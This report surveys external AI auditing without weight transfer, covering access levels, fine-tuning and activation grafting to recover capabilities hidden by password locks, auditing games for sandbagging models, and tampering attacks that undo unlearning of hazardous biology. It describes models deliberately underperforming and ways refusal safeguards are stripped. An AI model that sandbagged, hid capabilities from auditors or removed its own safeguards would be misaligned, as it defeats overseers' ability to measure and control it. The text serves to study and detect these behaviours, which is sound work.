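# Fine-tuning and white-box testing of AI models by outside auditors without transfer of the weights

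## What an auditor can learn at each depth of access

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system by people independent of its developer. For large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work concerns dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Auditors usually prompt the model with questions and tasks and grade its responses.

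When a model fails a test, either it cannot do the task or the auditor did not find a way to make it show that it can. The methods that best distinguish these explanations require access to the model's internals, which developers guard closely because anyone who copies them has the model. Auditing without weight transfer means letting outsiders use those methods while the developer keeps control of the model.

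### One small model and one question

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the learned numbers used in that arithmetic, and they stay the same across inputs. The activations are the intermediate results, which change with each input. Weight transfer means giving the auditor a readable copy of the weights.

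Real models have billions of weights, but the last step of an invented miniature model is enough to show what an auditor could do with them. The test question is "Which enzyme cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC?", and the answer, which is textbook biology, is EcoRI. The model can give only three replies, "Sorry", "EcoRI" and "BamHI" (an enzyme that cuts at a different sequence). Its earlier layers turn the question into two activations, with values 1 and 2. Each reply has two weights, and its score is the first weight times the first activation plus the second weight times the second activation. The model converts the scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all three exponentials. "Sorry" gets a probability of 72% and "EcoRI" gets 27%.

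Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. An auditor who trained the miniature on the GAATTC question would simply teach it the answer, so the auditor picks another one: "Which enzyme cuts DNA at GGATCC?" The answer is BamHI, and the activations for this question are 3 and 0. Training needs gradients, which are numbers that give the effect of a small change in each weight on the error. Here the error is the negative logarithm of the right reply's probability, and the gradient for a weight is

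(probability of the reply − 1 if it is the right reply, or − 0 if it is not) × activation.

On the GGATCC question, the miniature gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.49, so the gradient for the first "Sorry" weight is 0.49 × 3, or about 1.46. One training step with a step size of 1 subtracts that amount, lowering the weight from 1 to −0.46. The same rule changes the other weights. The auditor then asks about GAATTC again.

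| Reply to the GAATTC question | Weights before | Score | Probability | Weights after | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 1, 1 | 3 | 72% | −0.46, 1 | 1.54 | 35% |
| EcoRI | 0, 1 | 2 | 27% | −0.07, 1 | 1.93 | 52% |
| BamHI | 1, −1 | −1 | 1% | 2.54, −1 | 0.54 | 13% |

EcoRI is now the most likely reply because the training removed most of the refusal that had outranked it. The training example never mentioned EcoRI, and EcoRI's own score fell a little. This is capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance the model could have given.

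The miniature is built so that the answer can be found. With a real model, it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or taught one. Bucknall and Trager (2023) argue in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that fine-tuning is most valuable to evaluators if it is seen as drawing out what a model learned in its original training.

*Frontier Lag* and other recent work treat the gap as a general defect of published test results. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in 2024 that on certain agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps) the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's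 score a lower bound, since an outsider with a better set-up or more computing power may get a higher score from the same model.

### Black box, grey box, white box

The usual division of access into three depths took its current form in 2024. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) restates it as the basis for three access levels it proposes for the EU's Code of Practice.

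With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. If the interface always returns the most likely reply, asking the enzyme question in the same words yields "Sorry" every time. If the interface instead samples replies according to their probabilities, EcoRI appears in about one reply in four, and twenty tries will almost certainly produce it. Prompting can therefore reveal a capability hidden behind a refusal, though it may take luck, rewording and many attempts. A developer can also make black-box testing much stronger without exposing any internals by offering a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. Charnock and colleagues count that as black-box access too.

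Grey-box access adds some internals, typically token scores or probabilities. In the miniature, the auditor reads "EcoRI, 27%" from a single query. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give a practical reason for wanting probabilities: without them, the evaluator would have to sample repeatedly to get a statistically sound average.

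With white-box access, the auditor can read the model's activations and train a probe on them, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input or the coming answer. The auditor can also change activations while the model runs. In the miniature, setting the first activation to zero on the GAATTC question makes "Sorry" and EcoRI equally likely, at just under 50% each, without changing any weights. The auditor can use gradients to search for prompts that raise the probability of a given answer, and can fine-tune the model with any examples and any definition of error.

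Sources disagree on whether fine-tuning counts as grey-box or white-box access. The 2024 definition includes it in white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box and reserve white-box for fine-tuning with a custom error function. The disagreement arises because someone can be allowed to change a model without being allowed to look inside it. For example, a developer can let customers fine-tune a model through a web interface without showing them the weights.

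### The 2024 case against prompting alone

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits," published in early 2024 by academics from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Stanford and elsewhere, argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Its main reason is that one prompt that draws out a capability proves the model has it, but ten thousand failed prompts don't prove the model lacks it unless the auditor can add some assumption about all the prompts nobody tried.

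Access to gradients lets an auditor run stronger attacks, which are searches for inputs that make a system misbehave. Gradients are harder to use on text, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount as a pixel can, but researchers have found ways around this. Attackers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models by running gradient searches on open models, then trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor can also attack a model's activations directly, without searching for words that would produce them.

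Reading activations can give an auditor evidence that a model lacks a behavior. The academics' example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. An auditor who can only prompt the model can only collect conversations and look for pandering. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to that claim. This would be stronger evidence than any number of transcripts.

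Fine-tuning bears most directly on dangerous capabilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but several experiments have shown that fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo that training. An auditor who fine-tunes a model can therefore look for dormant abilities and test what a thief, or a customer with fine-tuning rights, could do with the model after release.

The argument from asymmetry is sound. The academics' claims about methods were weaker when they made them, because the evidence came partly from image classifiers and small models, and they themselves called the tools for reading activations imperfect. They also did not measure how much a competent prompting audit of a large language model misses. Measuring that requires experiments in which the experimenter knows what the model can do.

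*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply by mathbabe, a working auditor of algorithms, rejects all five of the academics' criticisms of black-box audits. It accepts that these audits cannot examine components separately, cannot reliably explain a decision and do little to help fix a fault. But it argues that these are not failings, because an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and fixing it is someone else's job. The academics also said that black-box auditors must guess which inputs to try. mathbabe responds by using all the historical data obtainable to see how the system treated actual people.

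This seems right for the audits mathbabe has in mind, such as whether a health-care algorithm treats black patients badly, but it applies poorly to dangerous capabilities. A new model has no historical record of helping with a biological attack, and waiting for one would be dangerous. An auditor also needs to know why a model failed to help, because a model that refused poses a different risk from one that wasn't able to, even where the transcripts look alike.

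*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and describes its results as faithful to how the system behaves in practice. A fine-tuned model differs from the product the public uses, so its score measures what somebody could turn that product into. The auditor has to argue separately that somebody outside the audit would be able to make such changes and would be likely to do so.

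Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers and examined 66 safety papers. The interviewees thought that evaluators could still do plenty of useful testing on the models of 2023 by sampling outputs alone, but they expected that to change as models grew more capable. Only 15 of the papers were about evaluation, and 5 of those relied entirely on a developer's programming interface, more than in any other field the study covered.

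### Two secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep the weights to themselves. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne mention training costs of tens of millions of dollars, the advantage a competitor would gain, and worries about national security and misuse. Even if the file stays on the developer's own machines, access to internals can reveal the weights. In the miniature, an auditor who sees both activations and scores for the two enzyme questions has two equations for each pair of weights. For "Sorry" they are *a* + 2*b* = 3 and 3*a* = 3, which give *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Two questions are therefore enough to copy the whole last layer. Large models are far harder to reconstruct, but Charnock and colleagues warn that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that activations and gradients may let an outsider recover some of its parameters.

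Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If the questions reach the developer, they may end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then means little. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves. As an early consequence of these concerns about secrecy, Bucknall and colleagues point out that the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles, not on the fully held-out set. Fine-tuning increases the risk of exposure because an auditor who trains a model on the developer's machines hands over the training examples as well as the questions.

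Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. Let P_M be what the model owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem when P_M ∩ R_E is not empty. The problem is mutual if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either, meaning that the owner also needs something the evaluator wants to hide. For example, the problem is mutual when an auditor wants gradients and has secret questions, and the developer wants to inspect whatever runs on its servers.

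### Access without possession

The idea of letting outsiders study a model they cannot take away goes back to Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). The paper uses the term for controlled interactions that let people use an AI system but prevent them from misusing it, or from modifying or reproducing it to get around the controls. Model weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use remotely. Shevlane compared sharing remote use to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers could use only through an interface.

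Shevlane intended structured access for research as well as commerce. An outside researcher could upload a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and send back the results. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* left open how much of a model's inner functioning a developer can expose without allowing an attacker to steal the model. Bucknall and Trager turned the idea into a specification for a "research API", a programming interface that gives trusted researchers token probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions and families of related models. Structured access in this form protects the developer's secrets better than the auditor's, because the developer can monitor what users send. Shevlane listed this monitoring as one of its advantages.

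There are four main ways to test a model without transferring its weights:

- Through a remote interface, the auditor sends requests or code to machines that the developer or a host controls, and gets back only permitted results.
- A secure enclave, a processor mode that encrypts memory and shields a computation from the machine's operator, can hold the model and the test questions together where neither side can read the other's.
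- Encrypted computation relies on mathematics for the same purpose, either by calculating on data that stay encrypted or by splitting the calculation among parties who never show each other their inputs.
- On the developer's premises, auditors use the developer's own machines under its supervision, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants.

Enclaves can be combined with multi-party computation, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses. It says any such scheme should be easy for the developer to set up, leak nothing about the model to the auditor or about the audit to the developer, and leave the developer's security intact. Enclave trials have since aimed to protect both parties' secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial with GPT-2, a small public model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes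 one with a proprietary Google model. Google DeepMind (2026) states that in this second trial the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts.

Hiding the auditor's prompts from the developer and the weights from the auditor still falls far short of letting the auditor train the model or read its activations. Each method should therefore be judged on whether it reveals more than prompting does, whether it can run without weight transfer and at what cost, and whether any developer has let an outsider use it.

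## Recovering capabilities that a model was trained to hide

If fine-tuning raises a commercial model's score from 40% to 60%, its ceiling might be 60% or 90%, so nobody can measure its elicitation gap directly. Researchers instead take a model with known abilities, train it to hide some of them, and measure how much of the hidden performance each method recovers.

The usual construction is a password-locked model. Its makers train it to answer well when the prompt contains a certain string, the password, and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. An experimenter then tries to get the good answers without the password. The recovery score gives the share of the hidden performance that came back:

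recovery score = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with the password − locked score)

Suppose a locked model scores 25% on a four-choice test, which is what guessing would give. With the password it scores 70%, and after fine-tuning it scores 65% without the password. The recovery score is (65 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) = 40 ÷ 45, or 89%. An auditor who relied on the locked score would underestimate the model by 45 points, compared with 5 points after fine-tuning.

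### Fine-tuning on a few good answers

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They locked open models with about 7 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading systems, on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, many of them written by GPT-4, and tested them on different problems.

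On tasks that called for long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, which has one-letter answers, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a whole worked solution and is easier to memorise.

Bad demonstrations were a bigger problem than scarce ones. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their level with the password, however many answers they trained on. Auditors testing for dangerous capabilities may well face this problem, since few people can write correct answers to the hardest questions about weapons. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude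 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

An auditor who can recognise good answers but can't write them can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code critiques. It did worse on maths, where the locked model was so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution, so training had few successes to reinforce.

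### Changing activations instead of weights

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which usually means adding chosen numbers to a model's activations while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden capabilities but steering could not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

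Le and colleagues dispute the conclusion about steering. The dispute matters for access because steering requires an auditor to read and overwrite a model's activations, but not to train the model or supply correct answers.

Their method, reference-grafting, starts with pairs of runs in which the model answers honestly in one and underperforms in the other. At each layer they average the activations for each kind of run and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction *v*, scaled to length 1, along which honest and underperforming runs differ. The position of any activation vector *h* along that direction is a single number, *h*·*v*, its coordinate. Grafting replaces this coordinate with *t*, the average coordinate in the honest runs:

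new *h* = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *tv*

With the activations 1 and 2 from the miniature model and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate along *v* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If the coordinate averages 5 in honest runs, grafting adds 2.8 times *v*, which changes the activations to 2.68 and 4.24 and raises the coordinate to 5. Grafting doesn't change anything the activations encode at right angles to *v*.

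Le and colleagues apply this at five layers at most. A search picks the layers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose edit brings the locked model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones. On three password-locked models, the chosen layers recovered 97% to 100% of the gap, compared with 74% to 82% for randomly picked layers.

They tested eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on grade-school science questions that they had kept out of the fitting. Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap and fine-tuning 90% to 103%. Adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%, and the same edit along a random direction at most 1%. Five of the eleven models show how much more erratic it was to set the coordinate to zero:

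| Model (billions of weights) | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Coordinate set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 98% | 102% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 (32) | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3 (4) | 101% | 101% | 77% |
| Llama 3 (8) | 96% | 92% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 100% | 100% | 101% |

The reason is that the lock behaves like a switch. In the smallest Qwen model, the coordinate was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it had the password. Le and colleagues moved the coordinate gradually from one value to the other. Accuracy stayed low for about 61% of the distance, up to a threshold near +31, then climbed steeply and levelled off. Zero is below that threshold, so setting the coordinate to zero would leave accuracy low. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, setting it to zero happened to be enough to unlock the model.

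Additive steering can fall short in the same way. A push of 40 would take the small Qwen model from −28 to +12 and change almost nothing. Le and colleagues offer this as the reason steering failed in earlier work. The explanation is plausible, but a large enough push should also cross the threshold, and their comparison of eleven models does not include additive steering. Better evidence comes from the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, where grafting recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two versions of Mistral 7B and 44% on a Gemma model.

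Grafting was less reliable outside multiple-choice questions. On code generation, it recovered 92% to 105% with three models specialised in code but only 39% with a general-purpose model, which also became worse at coding when it had the password. Le and colleagues also tested a harder type of trained model, on which grafting recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

The method's main difficulty is getting the honest runs, because an auditor would not have the password that Le and colleagues had. Two pairs of runs were enough to recover 97% of the gap, and five pairs recovered all of it. A few unlocked answers to the harmless science questions also recovered about 90% of the gap on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without any password, recovery fell to about 28%. A direction that they fitted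 on a model *told* to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing from a model *trained* to do so.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) partly got around the missing password by starting the locked model's reply with a short phrase committing it to the correct answer and letting it continue. This technique, called prefilling, recovers some of the hidden performance on its own, and they used the prefilled runs as a stand-in for honest ones.

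They compared the behaviour of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each condition, they drew a network linking the 25% of head pairs whose activations varied together most strongly, then sorted the heads into communities. In four models with 20 to 70 billion weights, instructions to answer wrongly weakened the links within communities with each of four sorting methods. The drops were small, from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, but rewording an honest instruction changed the figure by at most 0.24 points.

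Switching off the heads that had lost the most links restored part of the performance. It raised the accuracy of a Mistral model told to underperform by 12 to 18 points on the full MMLU test, depending on how Niyigaba and colleagues measured the links. Switching off random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy slightly. The researchers then trained small adjustments to the selected heads and left the rest of the model unchanged. With four demonstrations, this brought a Qwen model told to underperform to 70% on MMLU. Full fine-tuning reached 64%, and its results varied widely between runs. With sixteen demonstrations, full fine-tuning scored slightly higher than adjusting the selected heads.

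Their results on password-locked models are harder to reconcile with those of Le and colleagues. On a locked Mistral model, full fine-tuning on a few demonstrations reached only 18% accuracy, LoRA (which trains small added matrices) 21%, and the head adjustments 52%. The small number of demonstrations may explain why fine-tuning did poorly, since Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds on multiple-choice questions. But the same model reached 51% with five solved examples in the prompt and 50% with prefilling, so an auditor with no access to internals would have done about as well as one using the most elaborate method in the study.

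### Auditors who did not know where to look

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to find out which models were sandbagging.

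In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, missing Cedar and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbagging. They based most of their verdicts on trying different prompts and looking for suspicious jumps in the score. This misled them because harmless models' scores often jumped as much as those of the sandbagging models, sometimes in response to text unrelated to the task. Probes on the activations did better, giving clearly raised readings for Cedar across many tests. But the probes also raised false alarms on harmless models, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on them.

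In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. For each test, they trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password, and the auditors confidently identified it as hiding capabilities. Oak underperformed on a cybersecurity task that involved using tools, but the auditors ran out of time to set up the same training for that task. Versions of Oak that they had trained on other tasks did no better on it, so they concluded that Oak was not hiding capabilities. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one demonstration of the cybersecurity task would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

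Even with fine-tuning, the auditors got only two of the five right. Training raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the auditors continued to accuse it of hiding capabilities. A reference model they knew was harmless also gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Part of these gains may have come from the auditors keeping whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, since picking the best of several noisy results raises any model's score.

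These false alarms matter if the auditor wants to accuse a model of sandbagging, but much less if the auditor wants to know what the model can do, because a harmless model that gains 10 points from one example was also performing below its potential. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the task being tested to remove any sandbagging, even when they cannot tell whether there was any.

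When the auditors removed refusals by training the models to comply with harmful requests, neither sandbagging model improved on the tests, and most scores fell. Testing the helpful-only models that some developers offer to outside auditors might therefore not reveal a capability of this kind.

### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

A developer unhappy with an auditor's result could say that the model had no such capability until the auditor trained it in. The auditing game produced one clear case of training adding a capability. After a single demonstration of tic-tac-toe, most of the models, including harmless ones, won nearly every game. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

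Testing on problems that differ from the training examples rules out this sort of copying, and using few examples makes it less likely that the model learned the skill from them. One solution to a programming problem doesn't contain enough information to teach a model to solve hundreds of others, so when a single example restores most of a model's coding performance, the model almost certainly had the skill already. The argument is weaker for MMLU, where Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples and the model could have learned something from them.

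A further control is to train on one subject and test on another. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 examples from a single area of maths, and performance in the other areas recovered as fully as when the examples covered all of them. With a model that they had locked on both maths and code, training on either one restored the other. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. If training were teaching the model new skills, it should help most on subjects close to the training examples, so this pattern suggests that training reveals capabilities the model already had. The evidence is not conclusive, because Taylor and colleagues' harmless reference model gained 10 points on the reasoning test after training on one coding example, which shows that some transfer happens in models that hide nothing.

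Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on poor answers from the weak model they had trained them to imitate. These answers show no more skill than the locked models already do. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so fine-tuning can recover some hidden capability even when the examples don't demonstrate it. The effect was far too small to explain the gains from good examples.

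The most direct check is to give the model the password, which raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity task by 13 points. After training on one demonstration, the score would have risen by about 35 points, which makes the recovery score roughly 270%. At most 13 of those points came from undoing the lock. The demonstration may have taught Oak something about using the tools, or corrected an ordinary weakness that the password did not affect. Taylor and colleagues warn that the larger figure could mislead an auditor about how much the model had been sandbagging. Even so, anyone able to fine-tune Oak could get the same 35-point gain.

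Grafting is less open to the objection because it makes the same edit to a handful of coordinates whatever the question is, and one number per layer cannot hold the answers to an exam. If a grafted model starts answering questions about hazardous biology, it must have had the knowledge already. An auditor with both methods could fine-tune to estimate how high the model can score, and graft to answer a developer who says the score came from the training.

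### Are artificial locks too easy?

The other serious doubt is whether any of these findings apply to models that nobody locked on purpose. Models sometimes underperform without a lock, and then there is no password to restore their full performance. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

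Greenblatt and colleagues list reasons to think that their locks are easier to undo than natural underperformance. A locked model follows a simple rule that depends on one string, whereas natural underperformance might depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also specially trained the strong behaviour before hiding it, so it may have been easier to elicit than a capability nobody had ever exercised.

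They tested part of this worry on a toy task, in which very small models applied a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task first and acquired the lock through later fine-tuning, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to recover to the same level, but they did unlock, and the total number of examples was still small. This is somewhat reassuring, though the models had only 18 million weights and the task has little in common with planning a cyberattack.

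To avoid passwords, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested, in varying words, that it was taking a test. The model learned its own way of answering wrongly. Grafting recovered 99% of the gap, and 101% and 95% in models from two other families. In a version that wrote free text instead of choosing a letter, however, grafting failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four usable runs. Le and colleagues leave open whether grafting would work on sandbagging that arises on its own, since the method needs some honest behaviour to start from.

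Taylor and colleagues think a model that arrives at sandbagging through its own reasoning could be easier to catch than theirs, because the reasoning might be visible, or harder, because the model might adapt to the auditor. Both of their sandbagging models were also built from the same base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Five examples in a prompt were enough to recover the locked Mistral models' answers, which suggests that some of the locks in this literature are weak even by the standards of black-box testing.

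If artificial locks are easier to overcome than real underperformance, the failures in these studies are stronger evidence than the successes. Prompting did not expose Cedar in 160 hours of work by auditors who knew that some of the five models were probably sandbagging, and there is little reason to expect it to do better against a subtler problem. Fine-tuning's near-complete recovery is closer to a best case. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that ordinary underperformance, where nobody has trained the good answers in beforehand, could take many more examples to correct. An auditor who fine-tunes a commercial model on four demonstrations and sees no gain therefore has weaker evidence that the model has no hidden capabilities than the recovery scores might suggest.

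## Fine-tuning and internal attacks on open-weight models

Password locks suppress capabilities for research, but developers also suppress them for practical reasons, by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous subjects. An auditor needs to know whether that suppression would survive an attack. Open-weight models are well suited to testing this because anyone can download the published weights, run every attack an outside auditor might want, and compare the results with what prompting would have found.

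### Unlearned biology

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, using Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of one subject and leave the rest of the model intact. The subject was biology that could help someone make a weapon. One method, representation rerouting, trains the model so that its activations on dangerous text no longer resemble the original ones. Erasure of language memory trains it to write like a model that never learned the subject. Tamper attack resistance runs simulated fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. Che and colleagues saved the model at eight points during training with each method, which gave 64 models, and added one published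 by other researchers.

They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. Since unlearning should lower that score without damaging anything else, they rated each method by

unlearning score = (loss on WMDP − loss in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP score − guessing score)

General ability here is a weighted average of two multiple-choice exams and a test of written conversation. Representation rerouting lowered the WMDP score from 70% to 26% and general ability by one point, so its unlearning score was (44 − 1) ÷ (70 − 25), or 0.96 out of 1. Tamper attack resistance lowered the WMDP score almost as much but lowered general ability by 38 points, so its unlearning score was 0.09.

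Che and colleagues then tried eleven attacks on every model. Five changed only the text of the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself. Two added optimised numbers to its activations, one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least, and three fine-tuned it, either on biology papers or on unrelated text from Wikipedia. Each attack had to work on all the questions at once, because a prompt tailored to a single question could make a model output the right letter even if it lacked the knowledge to answer.

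| Unlearning method | WMDP score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation test (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

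On average across the eight methods, the best prompt attack raised the score by 4.5 points and the best tampering attack raised it by 34. With the original model's 70% counted as full performance, the recovery score for representation rerouting was 5% with prompts and 91% with tampering. The only method that withstood the attacks was tamper attack resistance, which had left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

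An auditor with only black-box access would have done no better than the prompt attacks in the table, and possibly worse. Two of the five attacks used gradients to choose the words of the prompt, and a third used token probabilities. An auditor who could see only the model's replies could have used only the other two, a hand-written prompt and a method in which another language model proposes and revises prompts.

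Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid every unlearning method within 16 steps, though their appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Such a small update on harmless text could hardly have taught the model the answers to questions about hazardous biology, so the model must have kept most of that knowledge through the unlearning.

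Fine-tuning also took a few dozen forward passes (runs of the model on an input) at most, while finding a prompt by gradient search took between 5,120 and 25,600. However, each training pass needs far more memory.

### Why a failed attack proves little

The asymmetry between successful and failed prompts applies to every kind of attack. Write *s(a)* for the score a model reaches under attack *a*, *A* for the set of all possible attacks, and *T* for the attacks the auditor actually tried. Then

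highest *s(a)* over *T* ≤ highest *s(a)* over *A*

The auditor wants to know the worst behavior that any attack could elicit from the model, but can report only the worst behavior found so far, which is a lower bound. A successful attack raises that bound, while a failed one rules out only that attack. Auditors cannot try every attack because, as Che and colleagues point out, there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

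For the model with representation rerouting, an auditor with only the five prompt attacks would have established a lower bound of 28%. That bound is correct but so close to chance that the auditor might well conclude that the unlearning had worked. Tampering raised the bound to 66%, and an untried attack may raise it further.

The meaning of the 66% figure depends on who might attack the model. If attackers could fine-tune it, the figure is a lower bound on what they can achieve. If the model stays behind an interface that only accepts prompts, Che and colleagues propose using the figure as a cautious upper estimate of the danger. It isn't a lower bound there, because nobody has shown that any prompt gets that far. An auditor could attack a model more harshly than any user can, just as engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use. If fine-tuning nearly always beats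 prompting, a model that stays weak after fine-tuning will probably stay weak under prompts that nobody has invented yet.

A failed attack can count as evidence only if its track record shows that it is usually at least as strong as the attacks the auditor is worried about.

### How well one attack predicts another

In tests so far, fine-tuning has usually matched or beaten prompt attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied another prompt attack, which its staff on the project kept secret from their co-authors. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

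Che and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine existing versions of the same Llama model, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt attack on every version except one that had been deliberately trained to comply with everything. It did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial attack that gradually gets a model to comply over several turns of conversation. A user with a good multi-turn attack may therefore get more harmful answers than an auditor would expect from a short fine-tuning test.

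Across the 65 models, the success rates of the prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so an auditor who has run two of them learns little from a third. Correlations involving tampering attacks were more varied and generally weaker. Che and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the results of each attack on each model, and found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation. An auditor could therefore predict some results from others, and would waste some effort by running many similar attacks.

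To measure the benefit of mixing attacks, Che and colleagues tried to predict the worst result that any prompt attack would achieve on a model from the results of four other attacks. Allowing tampering attacks among the four improved the prediction from *r* = 0.77 to *r* = 0.83. They think this understates the benefit, because the predicted prompt attacks resembled each other more than a new attack would. Tampering attacks did not consistently help predict the *average* result of the prompt attacks.

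Oddly, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text were among the best predictors of the success of the Institute's secret attack, though neither had anything to do with biology. Fine-tuning on biology papers was better for setting a cautious upper estimate. Untargeted damage to a model may expose how shallow its unlearning is, but the experiments don't establish why these attacks were good predictors.

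An attack's success on one test predicted its success on another much less well. After Che and colleagues controlled for the general link between scores on the two tests, most attacks' success on WMDP only weakly predicted their success on the Institute's own test of dangerous biology. An auditor who has fine-tuned a model on one dangerous subject should therefore expect to repeat the work for the next.

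Charnock and colleagues cite this study in arguing that access to internals reduces false negatives, meaning undetected dangerous capabilities. The study supports their argument, though every model in it descends from the same 8-billion-weight Llama. For open-weight models in general, the threat is already real. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper, who co-wrote the study, puts the number of open models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

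### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

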